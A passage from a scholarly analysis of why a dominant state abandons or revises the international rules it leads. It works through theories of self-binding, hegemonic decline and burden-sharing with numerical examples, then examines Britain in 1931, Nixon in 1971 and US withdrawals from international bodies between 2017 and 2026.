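Legro (2011) argues in *Sell Unipolarity?* that the Bush administration deliberately gave up the expansive strategy in its second term, from 2005 to 2009. In March 2005, for example, the United States abstained when the Security Council referred the atrocities in Darfur to the International Criminal Court, although it could have vetoed the referral. We would expect a government to move back towards the rules in this way if it learned that it gained less from acting alone than it had thought. But Jervis had another reason to expect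 a retreat. He thought American voters would stop supporting the spread of democracy abroad if it became costly and produced instability.

### September 11 and Bush's beliefs

By 2001 the United States had been far ahead of every rival for ten years, and for most of that time its policy was conservative. Its lead alone therefore can't explain when it turned against the order. Jervis gives considerable weight to two other causes, the attacks of September 11 and the beliefs of the president.

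The attacks greatly increased Bush's sense of threat and strengthened his belief that tyranny and terrorism were closely linked. Jervis accepts that this belief was probably sincere but doubts it was well founded, since most undemocratic governments avoid terrorism apart from killing opponents in exile. He also thinks the remedy was out of proportion to the danger, because terrorists without nuclear weapons or deadly contagious diseases cannot do great damage. Yet many educated Americans, including some who opposed the invasion of Iraq, agreed that the world had to change. Jervis takes this as a sign of a deeper cause than the attacks.

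September 11 may have made it easier for the United States to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and reject the court, but it did not create the wish to do either. Bush had said in May 2001 that the country needed to move beyond the treaty, and American objections to the court were older than his presidency. The turn to preventive war, by contrast, came after the attacks. According to Jervis, Bush had no deeply rooted views on foreign policy as late as September 10, but within days of the attacks he was committed to preventive action and to spreading democracy.

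Jervis traces this speed to Bush's attraction to certainty and grand gestures, and even more to his religious conviction. Bush had turned his own life around by turning to Christ, and he was ready to believe that whole societies could change as completely. He saw the world in terms of good and evil, and after the attacks he felt he had found his mission. But Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld, who helped shape the doctrine, had quite different personalities, so Jervis also points to American political culture, especially Woodrow Wilson's idea that democracies are naturally peaceful and that the United States can spread them. This might explain why people across the government found the doctrine attractive, but the culture was much the same in the 1990s, so it does not explain the timing either.

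Comparing Bush with Clinton gives a rough idea of what each cause contributed. Clinton signed the court's treaty but advised against sending it to the Senate until other states had met American concerns. He also wanted some missile defences and tried to persuade Russia to amend the 1972 treaty. Both presidents found the same rules inconvenient, as one would expect if the problem came from the country's position. But Clinton tried to change the rules by agreement, while Bush was willing to leave the treaties.

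Legro doubts that a state's position explains much about its conduct. After 1919 the United States was the most powerful country in the world, but it cut its forces and declined to lead. In 1945 it produced about half the world's output, and it built alliances and institutions. After 1991 it did little to remake international bodies, although many people thought it had an ideal chance to do so. He concludes that American conduct varied more with the country's ideas than with its power.

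The comparison is damaging to any theory based on power alone, but less so to the compliance condition, which depends on the gap between c and p. In 1919 the United States had no international order of its own to break. In 1945 it needed allies, and soon needed them against the Soviet Union, so their consent was valuable. It had both an established order and no rival only after 1991. Its restraint over the following decade is still a problem for the argument. With a large lead, the United States could bear the consequences of breaking certain rules, but whether it did seems to have depended on who was in office and, for preventive war, on an attack that nobody in the 1990s had planned for.

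### Binding oneself while strong

Ikenberry (2000) argues in *After Victory* that a large lead gives a state good reason to accept rules. He compares victory in a major war to a windfall. The winner can use its new power to dominate the other states, abandon them and go home, or try to build a lasting order that they will accept. A farsighted winner builds the order, but first it has to persuade the others that it will not dominate or abandon them later. It does this by self-binding, which means accepting limits on its own power, so that the others will join the order and keep it in place after the winner's advantage has gone.

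The best time to make this bargain is when the winner is strongest. Other states will offer something in return for restraint only if the country could do them serious harm. Ikenberry remarks that few governments would care much if Chad offered to bind itself. The promise also has to be credible, which in his view gives democracies an advantage. After 1945, for example, the United States bound itself to common trade rules. Judith Goldstein and Joanne Gowa, whom he cites, argue that smaller states would not otherwise have risked opening their markets.

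Self-binding is like an investment, and its value depends on how long the leading state expects to stay ahead. The compliance condition can show this if p is allowed to fall. Suppose the leading state can now get 12 per period by acting alone, which is more than the 10 it gets under the rules. It expects this advantage to last for T periods, after which it will get only 4 alone. If it keeps the rules, other states will go on observing them after its decline, so it will still get 10. With d = 14 and δ = 0.9 as before, keeping the rules is worth 100, and breaking them is worth

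122 − 72 × 0.9^T.

If the leading state's advantage will last 5 periods, breaking the rules is worth about 79, and the state should follow them. At 11 periods, breaking them is worth just over 99, and following them is still slightly better. At 12, breaking them is worth nearly 102, and the rules fail because the state does better without them. Following the rules gives the leading state a lower payoff now in return for protection later, and that protection is worth less to it today the further off its decline is.

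The calculation also assumes that the rules will outlast the leading state's advantage. In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, a review of *After Victory*, the realist Randall Schweller is sceptical of the book's idea of binding institutions. If other states would drop the rules as soon as the leader weakened, the leader would get 4 after its decline whatever it had done before. In this example, it would then never be better off keeping the rules, however soon the decline was due.

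American expectations changed in a way that would weaken self-binding. In the 1980s many scholars thought the United States was in decline. In the 1990s the prevailing view was that its dominance would be brief, according to Nuno Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* (2011), a study of war under a single great power. In 1999 William Wohlforth argued that it would last for decades. Three years later Bush told graduating cadets at West Point that the United States had, and intended to keep, "military strengths beyond challenge". He was stating an intention rather than making a forecast, but he would have been unlikely to say this if he had expected an early decline.

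Ikenberry acknowledges that the Bush administration was a puzzle for his theory. The strong version of his claim was that the United States was too entangled in institutions and alliances to free itself. The weaker version was that a president could try, but wouldn't want to and would suffer consequences for doing so. Bush wanted to try and did. Ikenberry thinks the administration may well have suffered consequences, and notes that it retreated in its last years, which gives the weaker version some support.

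Ikenberry's later account of the bargain leaves more room for such a turn. He now argues that a leading state will offer less restraint when other states' behaviour matters less to it, or when it doubts that they will follow the rules. He explains the difference between American alliances in Europe and Asia this way. The United States wanted a great deal from Western Europe after 1945 and bound itself closely to the region through NATO. It was more dominant in East Asia and wanted less there, so it signed separate treaties that left it freer. Other states want restraint most from a leader that could easily harm them, but such a leader may need little that they could offer in exchange.

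How long the advantage lasts may depend partly on how the leading state behaves. *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (Monteiro, 2014) argues that in a world with nuclear weapons, a single great power can keep its position for a long time, depending on its strategy. If breaking the rules drives other states to build up their own power sooner, the leading state has to weigh the lost years against the benefits of breaking them. In the example, an advantage of 20 periods would justify breaking the rules, but not if breaking them cut it to 10.

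## When the order costs the leading state more than it returns

A leading state can also turn against its order because it is losing its lead. It still pays most of the cost of running the order, while other states grow and take a larger share of the benefits. In the compliance condition, the payoff from keeping the rules (c) then falls towards what the state could get alone (p), even if p has not risen.

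*War and Change in World Politics* (Gilpin 1981) gives the best-known account of the costs. A leading state pays for armed forces, subsidies to allies, foreign aid and the upkeep of the world economy. Gilpin counts this spending as a drain because it adds nothing to what the country can produce, so the state needs a steady economic surplus to afford it. While the state is rising, its surplus grows faster than these costs, but later the costs grow faster.

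He gives several reasons for the reversal. Growth slows as the innovations behind it yield less. The best weapons become more expensive, and rivals learn to make them. A richer population also wants to consume more and to have more public services. If defence and consumption both take a larger share of national income, less is left for investment, which slows later growth and makes the costs harder to meet.

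The claim about defence is the weakest of these for modern states. Gilpin partly concedes this, noting that military power has taken a smaller share of national income than it once did. American defence spending fell from about 9 percent of output around 1960 to between 3 and 4 percent in recent years. So the case for this mechanism depends less on rising costs than on who gets the benefits.

### A shrinking share

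Suppose an order gives its members combined benefits of 100 a year and costs the leading state 30 a year to run. If the leading state receives 45 percent of the benefits, it gains 15 after costs. If its share falls to 25 percent, it loses 5. It breaks even at 30 percent, and below that it does better to stop paying.

If the order yields total benefits of 100, and Gilpin is right and its cost to the leading state rises from 30 to 40, the state needs 40 percent of the benefits to break even instead of 30. Growth in the order lowers the share it needs. If total benefits rise to 150, a quarter of them is 37.5, which still covers a cost of 30. A leading state can therefore lose share for decades and still gain more than it spends if the order grows fast enough.

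The total also hides differences between duties. The table divides the same 100 and 30 among three of them.

| Duty | Cost to the leading state | Benefit to all members | Leader's net at a 45 percent share | Leader's net at a 25 percent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting shipping | 12 | 50 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| Backing the common currency | 10 | 30 | 3.5 | −2.5 |
| Keeping its market open | 8 | 20 | 1 | −3 |
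| Total | 30 | 100 | 15 | −5 |

At a 25 percent share, the state loses 5 if it keeps all three duties and collects nothing from the other members. If it leaves and lets the order collapse, it nets zero. If it can separate the duties, it can keep protecting shipping, drop the other two and net 0.5. If it keeps all three and collects 10 from the other members, it nets 5. If it could collect 20, it would net 15, as much as it did at its height.

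Revision therefore leaves the leading state better off than exit here, but only because the order needs that state. If the other states could maintain the order without it and couldn't exclude it from the benefits, its best choice would be to stop contributing, since it would still receive 25.

Gilpin finds that declining powers have tried to raise more money through taxes, tribute, inflation or better terms of trade, and to cut their commitments. Raising money can provoke revolt, as it did when Athens demanded more tribute from its allies. Cutting commitments signals weakness, so allies may look for a deal with the rising power while rivals press harder. Gilpin thinks this is why states seldom cut commitments voluntarily, although he counts Britain before 1914 as a success. It made concessions to the United States and reached understandings with other powers to concentrate on Germany.

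### Who pays instead

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued in 1973 that the world economy needs one state to keep it stable. He blamed the Great Depression on the lack of a country willing to lend in a crisis and keep its market open. On this view, the order ends when the leading state stops providing this support.

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, pointed out that the argument assumes other states cannot act together. If they can, a small group can take over the cost when its members' combined benefits exceed it. In the example, a leading state with 25 percent and a second state with 20 percent would receive 45 between them, enough to cover the cost of 30. Snidal concluded that the leader's decline might even produce a better and fairer result for the group as a whole. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International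 Cooperation*, thought his model was faulty but supported his conclusion, and added that the leader itself might gain from its decline.

The leader might gain because decline makes its threats believable. At a 45 percent share, it would lose 15 a year by leaving the order, so the other states can expect it to keep paying. At 25 percent, it would save 5 a year by leaving, so they have to take its threat to leave seriously.

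In *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers*, Hausken and Plümper (1996) compare what the international order costs and returns for the United States, the European Community and Japan. They set each one's benefit at ten times its share of the combined output of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The cost is 4.2 if the United States pays alone. If two of them share it, coordination raises the total to 6.6, and each pays half. Japan does best by paying nothing in both years they examine.

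| | 1960 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of OECD output | 50 percent | 40 percent |
| European share of OECD output | 35 percent | 35 percent |
| United States pays alone | US 0.8, Europe 3.5 | US −0.2, Europe 3.5 |
| United States and Europe share the cost | US 1.7, Europe 0.2 | US 0.7, Europe 0.2 |
| Nobody pays | US 0, Europe 0 | US 0, Europe 0 |

In 1960 Europe had no reason to contribute. The United States would rather have shared the cost, but it still preferred paying alone to losing the order, so Europe could get a payoff of 3.5 without contributing. By 1975 the United States was better off with no order than paying for it alone. Europe then had to choose between sharing the cost, for a payoff of 0.2, and getting nothing.

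But Europe gains little from sharing, and each side will contribute only if it expects the other to. A stand-off in which neither contributes is therefore also stable, though both would prefer to escape it. Hausken and Plümper think this happened between about 1970 and 1975 and helped end the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates, which governments had agreed on in 1944. They believe the United States and its partners then gradually learned to share the job.

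The dates depend on the order's assumed cost. At a cost of 4.2, the United States stops making a net gain when its share drops below 42 percent, around 1968 in the model. At 3.9, it would still have had a net gain in 1975. The model shows how a change in shares could shift the burden, but it is poor evidence of when the shift became necessary.

### How the leader's size changes the order

A leading state can also change how many states it asks to contribute and how much it asks of them. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London 2008) models this choice. In each period the leading state names a group of contributors and an effort level, a, that every member must match. A member of size w gives up a^γ to produce w·a^β of a benefit that all states enjoy. Since β is less than 1 and γ is more than 1, each additional unit of effort adds less to the benefit and more to what the member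 gives up. If a member shirks, the whole group stops contributing for T periods and then resumes.

A state that shirks saves its own effort for one period and still enjoys what the rest produce. It then loses all the benefits while the group is idle. A large state also loses a good deal of its own output when it shirks, whereas a small one hardly notices the difference. With δ as the weight on the next period, C as the combined size of the contributors other than the leader, and w_h as the leader's size, a member contributes only if

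w ≥ [(1 − δ^(T+1))·a^(γ−β) − (δ − δ^(T+1))·(C + w_h)] / (1 − δ).

The right-hand side rises with *a*, so the smallest members drop out as the leading state demands more. The leading state must also be willing to stop contributing when another member shirks, or its threat is not credible. This is hard for a very large state, because it produces so much of the benefit that stopping would hurt it more than losing a small partner would.

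Stone and colleagues simulated thousands of systems, varying the leader's size from 0.65 to 1 while holding the others' combined size at 2. In systems made up mostly of small states, the largest leader demanded an effort of 2.86 and the smallest 1.80. But the largest leader's contributors had a combined size of only 0.64, compared with 0.88 for the smallest leader's. A larger leader therefore gets deeper cooperation from fewer states.

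In the model, the leading state can also exclude states that don't contribute from the benefits, at a cost. Exclusion appeals more to larger leading states because they have more trouble with free riders. If exclusion is too costly, they build institutions that detect and punish shirking sooner. Cooperation becomes easier in the model as the leading state declines, so Stone and colleagues conclude that scholars have focused on the wrong puzzle and should instead explain why the United States built open institutions in the 1940s, when it was strongest. They suggest that the Soviet threat made it too dangerous to exclude potential allies.

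On this account, decline should bring a broader and less demanding order rather than a collapse. But two of the model's assumptions limit how well it applies to a leader in decline. States keep the same size throughout each game, so the leader never prepares for a weaker future. The model also requires equal effort from every contributor, though the paper acknowledges that if the leading state could set a separate quota for each country, it would do better and every country would join.

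### A trading system of rules or of power

*Equilibrium Trade Regimes* (Carvalho, Monte and Ornelas, 2025), a paper presented at the American Economic Association's 2026 meeting, models a leading economy that can foresee losing its place. In each period, the largest economy chooses between a trading system based on rules and one based on power. In the rules-based system, countries exchange balanced concessions and extend them to all members. In the power-based system, the leader bargains with each country and uses its size to get better terms. Creating a system of rules is expensive, but keeping or dropping one costs nothing.

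The model assumes that an overwhelmingly large leader, which the paper calls a "hegemon", prefers rules. Without them, as Goldstein and Gowa argued about the United States after 1945, small countries would not risk opening their markets, because the leader could demand a better deal once their industries depended on selling to it. A leader with a smaller advantage, which the paper calls "dominant", can bargain hard without scaring its partners away, and it gains in the short run by doing so.

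It follows that only an overwhelming leader will create rules, but a weaker leader may keep the rules it inherits. In the paper's numerical example, two countries get 1 each per period under rules. If a leader with a modest lead switches to power, it gets 1.1 and the other country gets 0.8. Compared with keeping the rules, the leader gains 0.1 in each period it stays ahead and loses 0.2 in each period after it falls behind. Ignoring discounting and any return to overwhelming size, it gains from the switch only if it expects to lead more than two-thirds of the time.

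Carvalho and colleagues test this by raising the chance that a leader with a modest lead keeps its position from one period to the next. At 10 percent, the rules survive under a fairly wide range of conditions. At 99 percent, they almost never survive, even if governments are very patient. As in Ikenberry's account of self-binding, a leader that expects to be overtaken soon has good reason to keep the rules. The rules are in most danger when the leader has lost its overwhelming advantage but still expects to stay first for a long time.

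The cost of creating rules has to fall within a middle range. If it is very low, a leader can drop the rules knowing that a later one will restore them. If it is very high, nobody creates them. A second large economy makes the system harder to uphold, since each of the two may leave the task to the other. According to the paper, a group of smaller states can coordinate more easily than two large ones, because none of them gains much by exploiting its market power. That gives some support to Snidal's view, but less if a declining leader's main partner is also its rival.

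By their figures, the American share of world output had fallen to 26 percent by 2023, when China's was 17 percent. They judge that the United States is now a leader of the weaker kind, with little chance of recovering its old position. They also consider revised rules that give the leader somewhat more and the other members less. If this transfer is large enough, every leader keeps the revised rules. In the numerical example, an extra 0.1 is always enough because it matches what the leader would gain through power, but the rules then give the other members little protection from the leader.

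The leader's reason for revising the order here differs from the one in the declining-share example. In this model, maintaining the rules places no burden on the leader, but it wants to use bargaining power that they restrain. The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that an overwhelmingly powerful leader prefers rules. The paper accepts that without this assumption, no leader in its model would ever create them.

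### Britain in 1931 and 1932

By 1931 the US economy had long been larger than Britain's, but London was still at the centre of the monetary and trading order that Britain had led before 1914. Under the gold standard, governments fixed the value of their currencies in gold and therefore against one another. Britain had returned to it in 1925 at the old rate of $4.86 to the pound, which made British exports expensive.

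The Depression then cut what Britain earned from the order. Its income from overseas investments fell from about £250 million in 1929 to about £170 million in 1931. Over the same two years, a surplus of about £100 million in its dealings with other countries became a deficit of about the same size.

The crisis began abroad, when Austria's largest bank failed in May 1931. In July a banking collapse in Germany trapped British funds there, and investors started to withdraw money from London. The Bank of England raised its interest rate from 2.5 to 4.5 percent and borrowed £50 million from the French and American central banks. On July 31 a government committee forecast a budget deficit of £120 million and called for large cuts. The Labour cabinet split over reducing unemployment benefit and resigned on August 24. A coalition government took over, borrowed another £80 million in New York and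 Paris, and cut the benefit by 10 percent.

It was not enough. Between mid-July and September 20, investors withdrew more than £200 million. Britain left the gold standard the next day, and by December the pound had fallen by about 30 percent against the dollar.

Britain suspended the gold standard without rejecting it. One government fell trying to keep it, and the next described the suspension as "for the time being". Britain still had some means of defending it, since the Bank of England had gold left and had kept its interest rate at 4.5 percent since the end of July. A higher rate might have slowed the withdrawals, but it would also have hurt an economy in which more than a fifth of insured workers had no job. Britain could no longer stay on gold without more hardship than its politicians and central bankers were willing to impose.

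Britain had more choice about ending free trade. The coalition won a huge majority in October 1931, most of it Conservative, and Neville Chamberlain, the finance minister, introduced a general tariff in February 1932. From March Britain charged 10 percent on most imports, but exempted goods from the empire and many foods and raw materials. In April it raised the duty on most manufactured goods to 20 percent. At a conference in Ottawa that summer, Britain and its dominions agreed to favour one another's products. The empire's share of British imports rose from less than a third in 1929 to about two-fifths in 1938.

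Chamberlain presented the tariff partly as a cure for the trade deficit, but the cheaper pound was already making imports more expensive and exports more competitive. His father, Joseph Chamberlain, had begun campaigning for imperial preference in 1903, when Britain was still on gold and could easily sustain free trade. So long-standing opponents of free trade won power during the Depression and replaced it with imperial preference.

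The theories only partly fit the British case. The declining-share argument explains why Britain gave up burdensome responsibilities, but not why it waited so long. Rivals had been catching up since about 1870, yet Britain kept free trade with few exceptions for another sixty years. The turn to imperial preference also does not fit easily with Stone and colleagues' model, which links discrimination to strong leaders. They could answer that Britain had less open trade to lose by discriminating, because other countries, including the United States in 1930, had already raised their tariffs.

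No group of states took over the burden either, though Snidal thought this possible. The United States and France held more than half of the world's monetary gold, and lenders in the two countries supplied the £130 million that Britain borrowed. But the loans ran out within weeks, and neither country took on the job of stabilising the system.

### The United States in 1971

Under the Bretton Woods system, the United States promised to sell gold to foreign governments at $35 an ounce, and most other governments fixed their currencies against the dollar. The United States could pay for imports and troops abroad in its own money. In return, it had to keep the promise credible, and it could not easily make its exports cheaper, because other governments set the exchange rates.

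This became harder as Western Europe and Japan recovered. The American gold stock fell from more than $24 billion in 1949 to about $10 billion in mid-1971. By then foreign governments and central banks held roughly three times that amount in dollars. The country was also heading for its first annual trade deficit since 1893. In May 1971 West Germany, which had been buying dollars to hold down the mark, stopped and let the mark float. In August Britain asked the United States to protect some of its dollar holdings against a devaluation.

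Richard Nixon met his economic advisers at Camp David from August 13 to 15 and then announced on television that the United States would stop exchanging dollars for gold and would add a 10 percent surcharge to about half of its imports. He also froze wages and prices for 90 days and cut foreign aid by 10 percent. His treasury secretary, John Connally, told the other governments that he wanted the American balance of payments to improve by $13 billion.

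The surcharge lasted four months. On December 18, at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, the main industrial countries agreed on new exchange rates. The yen rose by about 17 percent against the dollar and the mark by almost 14 percent, and the official price of gold went up to $38. The United States lifted the surcharge two days later but did not resume gold sales. The new rates failed as well, and by March 1973 the main currencies were floating.

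This closely resembles a leading state making others pay for an order that now costs it more than it returns. In his speech, Nixon said it was time for the allies "to bear their fair share of the burden of defending freedom". He used the surcharge to get other governments to raise the value of their currencies and dropped it once they did. A working party of the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, found that the surcharge broke agreed tariff ceilings. The United States defended it as an emergency measure for its balance of payments and did not argue that the ceilings themselves were wrong.

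The United States could not have redeemed all those dollars in gold. It could have defended the dollar for longer with higher interest rates and lower spending, but unemployment was about 6 percent and Nixon faced an election in 1972. Like British leaders in 1931, he refused to accept the harm this would do at home. The United States rejected one monetary obligation that had become too burdensome and broke a trade rule for a few months, but it stayed in the order's alliances and other institutions.

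Britain, by contrast, had won no concessions when it left gold. Nixon won some because other countries still depended on the American market and, for West Germany and Japan, on American protection. A declining leader can win concessions only while it still has enough power to threaten others. The change in American policy therefore reflected both the country's shrinking share and its remaining strength.

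### Telling the two causes apart

A state that breaks rules because it no longer needs them is likely to do so when its lead is greatest, while a state that finds the order too expensive is likely to turn against it as its lead shrinks. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty when it had no rival, and ended gold sales when Europe and Japan were catching up.

The two commitments also required the United States to give up different things. The missile treaty limited its freedom of action but cost it almost no money, whereas the gold promise was draining its reserves and hurting its exporters. When the leading state objects to the cost, other states can keep it in by paying more. Nixon withdrew the surcharge once the exchange rates had changed, but it is hard to see what payment from Russia would have kept George W. Bush in the missile treaty.

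Withdrawals are an incomplete test. They were most frequent in Clinton's second term and Bush's first, when the American lead was very large, which favours the argument from growing advantage. But a declining leader can do better by charging others or breaking selected rules than by leaving. The ExitUS data leave out such acts, so they will tend to miss the kind of revision that a shrinking share should produce. Trade policy offers some evidence of such revision. Carvalho and colleagues cite research that dates the first systematic American violations of trade rules to Reagan's presidency, when the country's share of world output was at a low point and Japan looked like a challenger.

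Researchers also need to choose their measure of the lead in advance. At market exchange rates, the American share of world output was about 31 percent in 2001, 21 percent in 2011 and 26 percent in 2023. The tariffs since 2017 therefore came during a decline or a recovery, depending on the starting year. A state can also be far ahead in one field while losing ground in another. In 2003 the United States had an enormous military lead, but its share of world output was much smaller than in the 1940s. The same government could break security rules because it felt strong and trade rules because it thought they cost more than they returned, so researchers need to test the two explanations separately for each institution.

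## The United States and its institutions, 2017 to 2026

Since 2017 American governments have left, obstructed or ignored institutions in trade, health, climate, arms control and human rights, and have returned to some of them. The timing and targets of these actions can be used to test the explanations that rely on growing advantage and shrinking returns. They also suggest a third explanation, based on who governs in Washington and which voters elected them.

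### The Appellate Body

The Appellate Body was the WTO's court of appeal. When one government accused another of breaking a trade rule, a panel ruled first, and either side could then appeal to three of the Appellate Body's seven members. The accused state could not veto the result, because WTO members adopt a ruling automatically unless all of them oppose it. But every WTO member has to agree to an appointment, so any one government can keep a seat empty.

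In 2016 Barack Obama's government blocked a second term for a South Korean judge on the WTO's Appellate Body, complaining that he had ruled on matters outside the disputes before him. From 2017 Trump's government blocked every appointment to the body. On December 10, 2019, the terms of two of the last three judges ended. An appeal needs three judges, so the body could no longer hear new appeals, as *U.S. Refusal to Appoint Members Renders WTO Appellate Body Unable to Hear* (2020) records.

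The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) set out the American case in its *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020). Its procedural complaints were that the judges missed their 90-day deadline, let colleagues finish cases after their terms had ended, and expected panels to treat earlier appeal decisions as binding. It also objected to the substance of some rulings, such as the ban on "zeroing". American officials base a penalty duty on how far a foreign firm undercuts a fair price. Under zeroing, they ignore the sales on which the firm did not undercut that price, which makes the duty higher. USTR argued that no WTO agreement prohibits the method and that the judges had invented the ban. The judges' defenders, whose arguments the Congressional Research Service summarises in *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*, reply that the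 Appellate Body had few resources and had to interpret vague texts.

A state that loses before a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel can now stop the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. The United States did this in October 2020, after a panel ruled against its tariffs on China, and again at a meeting in February 2026, in a dispute over tax credits for clean energy. At the February meeting it also blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal from 130 countries to start filling the seats (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). By September it had blocked the proposal 100 times, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. In the *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026*, the European Union complained that the WTO has not guaranteed a binding ruling with a right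 of appeal since December 2019.

The United States has not left the WTO, though. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) shows American diplomats pressing the EU to approve genetically modified crops faster and supporting a request by India and Taiwan for more time to settle a dispute. The diplomats also reported on American compliance with old rulings, including one in a case about steel duties that Japan won in 2001. In the 269th update on that case, the administration still promised only to confer with Congress.

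At the same meeting, the United States said it was still concerned that Indonesia had not complied with a ruling on its import restrictions. It added that it looked forward to Indonesia carrying out a trade agreement the two countries had signed in February, in which Indonesia promised to deal with the matter. The United States had won its case under common rules but was relying on its own bargaining power to enforce the result, which is close to the power-based trading system that Carvalho and colleagues describe.

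### Exits and returns, 2017 to 2024

The first Trump administration left several other institutions or gave notice that it would. Joe Biden reversed some of these decisions but not others. For example, the United States left UNESCO in 2018 and rejoined in 2023.

| Institution or agreement | First Trump administration | Biden |
|---|---|---|
| Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement not yet in force | Withdrew the American signature, January 2017 | Did not rejoin |
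| Iran nuclear deal | Left, May 2018 | Negotiated but did not return |
| UN Human Rights Council | Left, June 2018 | Won a seat for 2022–24 |
| Treaty with Russia banning intermediate-range missiles | Left, August 2019 | No return |
| Paris climate agreement | Left, November 2020 | Rejoined, February 2021 |
| Open Skies Treaty on observation flights | Left, November 2020 | Did not rejoin |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | Gave notice, July 2020 | Cancelled the notice, January 2021 |

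Biden returned to the international bodies on climate, health and human rights, where his party disagreed with Trump's. He kept Trump's main trade decisions, including most of the tariffs on China and the blockade of the Appellate Body. The missile treaty is a poor example of a leading state turning on its own rules, because the United States left on the grounds that Russia had broken it, and its NATO allies agreed.

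### The second Trump administration

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump began withdrawing the United States again from the WHO and the Paris Agreement. He also notified the OECD that its global tax deal, which includes a minimum tax on large companies, had no force in the United States. In February he ended American participation in the Human Rights Council and barred funding for the UN agency that helps Palestinian refugees. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations*, lists all of these actions. Leaving the Human Rights Council changed little, because the country's term had already ended in December.

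It took the United States a year to leave the WHO. When Congress approved membership in 1948, it reserved the right to leave with a year's notice, provided the United States paid what it owed for the current year. In *Termination of US Membership in the World Health Organization*, Secretary of State Rubio and Health Secretary Kennedy declared the exit complete on January 22, 2026. They also complained that the WHO had not approved the withdrawal and was claiming money from the United States.

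In April 2025 Trump announced a tariff of 10 percent on goods from almost every country, with higher rates for dozens of them. WTO members have promised to keep their tariffs below agreed ceilings and to charge one another the same rates. These tariffs broke both promises. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of the tariffs did not authorise them, and the administration turned to other trade laws, including Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets a president punish practices he considers unfair. Brazil has complained to the WTO about the Section 301 duties on its goods, the WTO reported in *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). WTO members considered its request for a dispute panel on November 24.

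Trump also used tariffs to change policies unrelated to trade. The political scientist Stephen Walt recounts in *The Predatory Hegemon* (2026) how Trump put a 40 percent tariff on Brazil in July 2025 to get its former president, Jair Bolsonaro, pardoned. Brazil refused, and in November Trump lifted part of the tariff, which had helped raise American food prices. In October 2025 his administration threatened tariffs and sanctions against countries that supported a charge on shipping emissions at the International Maritime Organization, another UN body. The members postponed the vote on the charge for a year.

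Denmark came under similar pressure over Greenland, its self-governing territory. Trump had talked of buying the island in 2019 and, once back in office, would not rule out taking it by force. In January 2026 he threatened new tariffs on eight European countries that opposed him, but within days he withdrew the threat and said he would not use force. The UN Charter bans both the threat and the use of force against another state's territory. Denmark is a NATO ally that the United States has promised to defend.

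Trump ordered his government to leave 66 international bodies, 31 of them part of the UN, in a memorandum of January 7, 2026. The Federal Register published it as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*. About 15 of the bodies appear from their names to deal with climate, the environment or clean energy, including the UN climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research. Others work on migration, women's rights, or the protection of children in war. A few are small and technical, such as the International Lead and Zinc Study Group and a forum of European highway laboratories. Trump added that he was still reviewing other organisations.

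The word "withdrawal" means different things on this list. A country can leave the climate convention, which is a treaty, by giving notice, but it cannot resign from the Department of Economic and Social Affairs, which is part of the UN's own staff. For UN bodies, the memorandum therefore defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding, as far as the law allows. Even for the others, the United States still had to take formal steps wherever a treaty or an organisation's rules required them, as the American Society of International Law (ASIL) noted.

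In September 2026 the United States told the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, that it was leaving the council's Group of States against Corruption (GRECO), which it had joined in 2000. Only Russia and Belarus had left before, according to ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026). A week earlier, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe had said that the United States had broken with past practice by declining to invite its observers to the November congressional elections.

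The Human Rights Council reviews the record of each UN member every four or five years or so, including those without a seat on the Council. The United States skipped its review in November 2025. The Council moved the date to November 10, 2026, hoping the government would change its mind, but the United States again refused. ABC News' *The US to become first nation to fully shun* (2026) quotes a State Department spokesperson who called the Council "irredeemable". Israel had missed a review in January 2013 but attended a later session that year.

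### What the United States kept

The United States is still one of the UN's 193 members and one of the five with a permanent seat and a veto on the Security Council. It continues to use that position, and in November 2025 it drafted the resolution in which the Council endorsed Trump's plan for Gaza. The 66 bodies do not include the WTO, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO, or the agencies that set standards for aviation and telecommunications or inspect nuclear sites.

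The United States has generally stayed in bodies where it has a veto or a large share of the votes, or which it clearly needs for practical reasons. Many of the bodies it left could advise, report or criticise, but could not bind it. If the government wanted to be free of every constraint, it started with some of the weakest, and it gave up little power by leaving these bodies.

### When an order loses support at home

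The compliance condition treats the state as a single actor that compares the order's benefits (c) with what it could get alone (p). But the people who make the decision need votes, and the order can make a country richer as a whole while making some of its voters poorer. After 1945 Western governments dealt with this by opening trade and spending more on welfare, an arrangement that the political scientist John Ruggie called embedded liberalism. If this spending fails to compensate the people who lose from trade, they can elect a government that leaves the order, even though c is still higher than p for the country.

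*Domestic Inequality, Heterogeneous Redistribution, and Exit from International Agreements* (Melnick 2024) models how an election can lead a country to leave a trade agreement. National income is higher if the country stays, but some voters lose from the agreement while the rest gain. Before any redistribution, the winners receive a larger share of national income inside the agreement than outside it.

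Two candidates compete. Each promises to stay or leave and also promises the winners a share θ of national income after taxes and transfers. Moving income away from the market's division costs a candidate κ(α − θ)²/2. For one candidate, L, κ is 1. For the other, H, it is higher, perhaps because of ideology, incompetence or a bureaucracy that resists. Voters judge the two by their own income, with each extra dollar mattering less to a richer voter, and by unrelated things that the model treats as chance. Each candidate then chooses the θ at which

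bΨ·λ/(1 − θ) = bΨ·(1 − λ)/θ + κ(α − θ).

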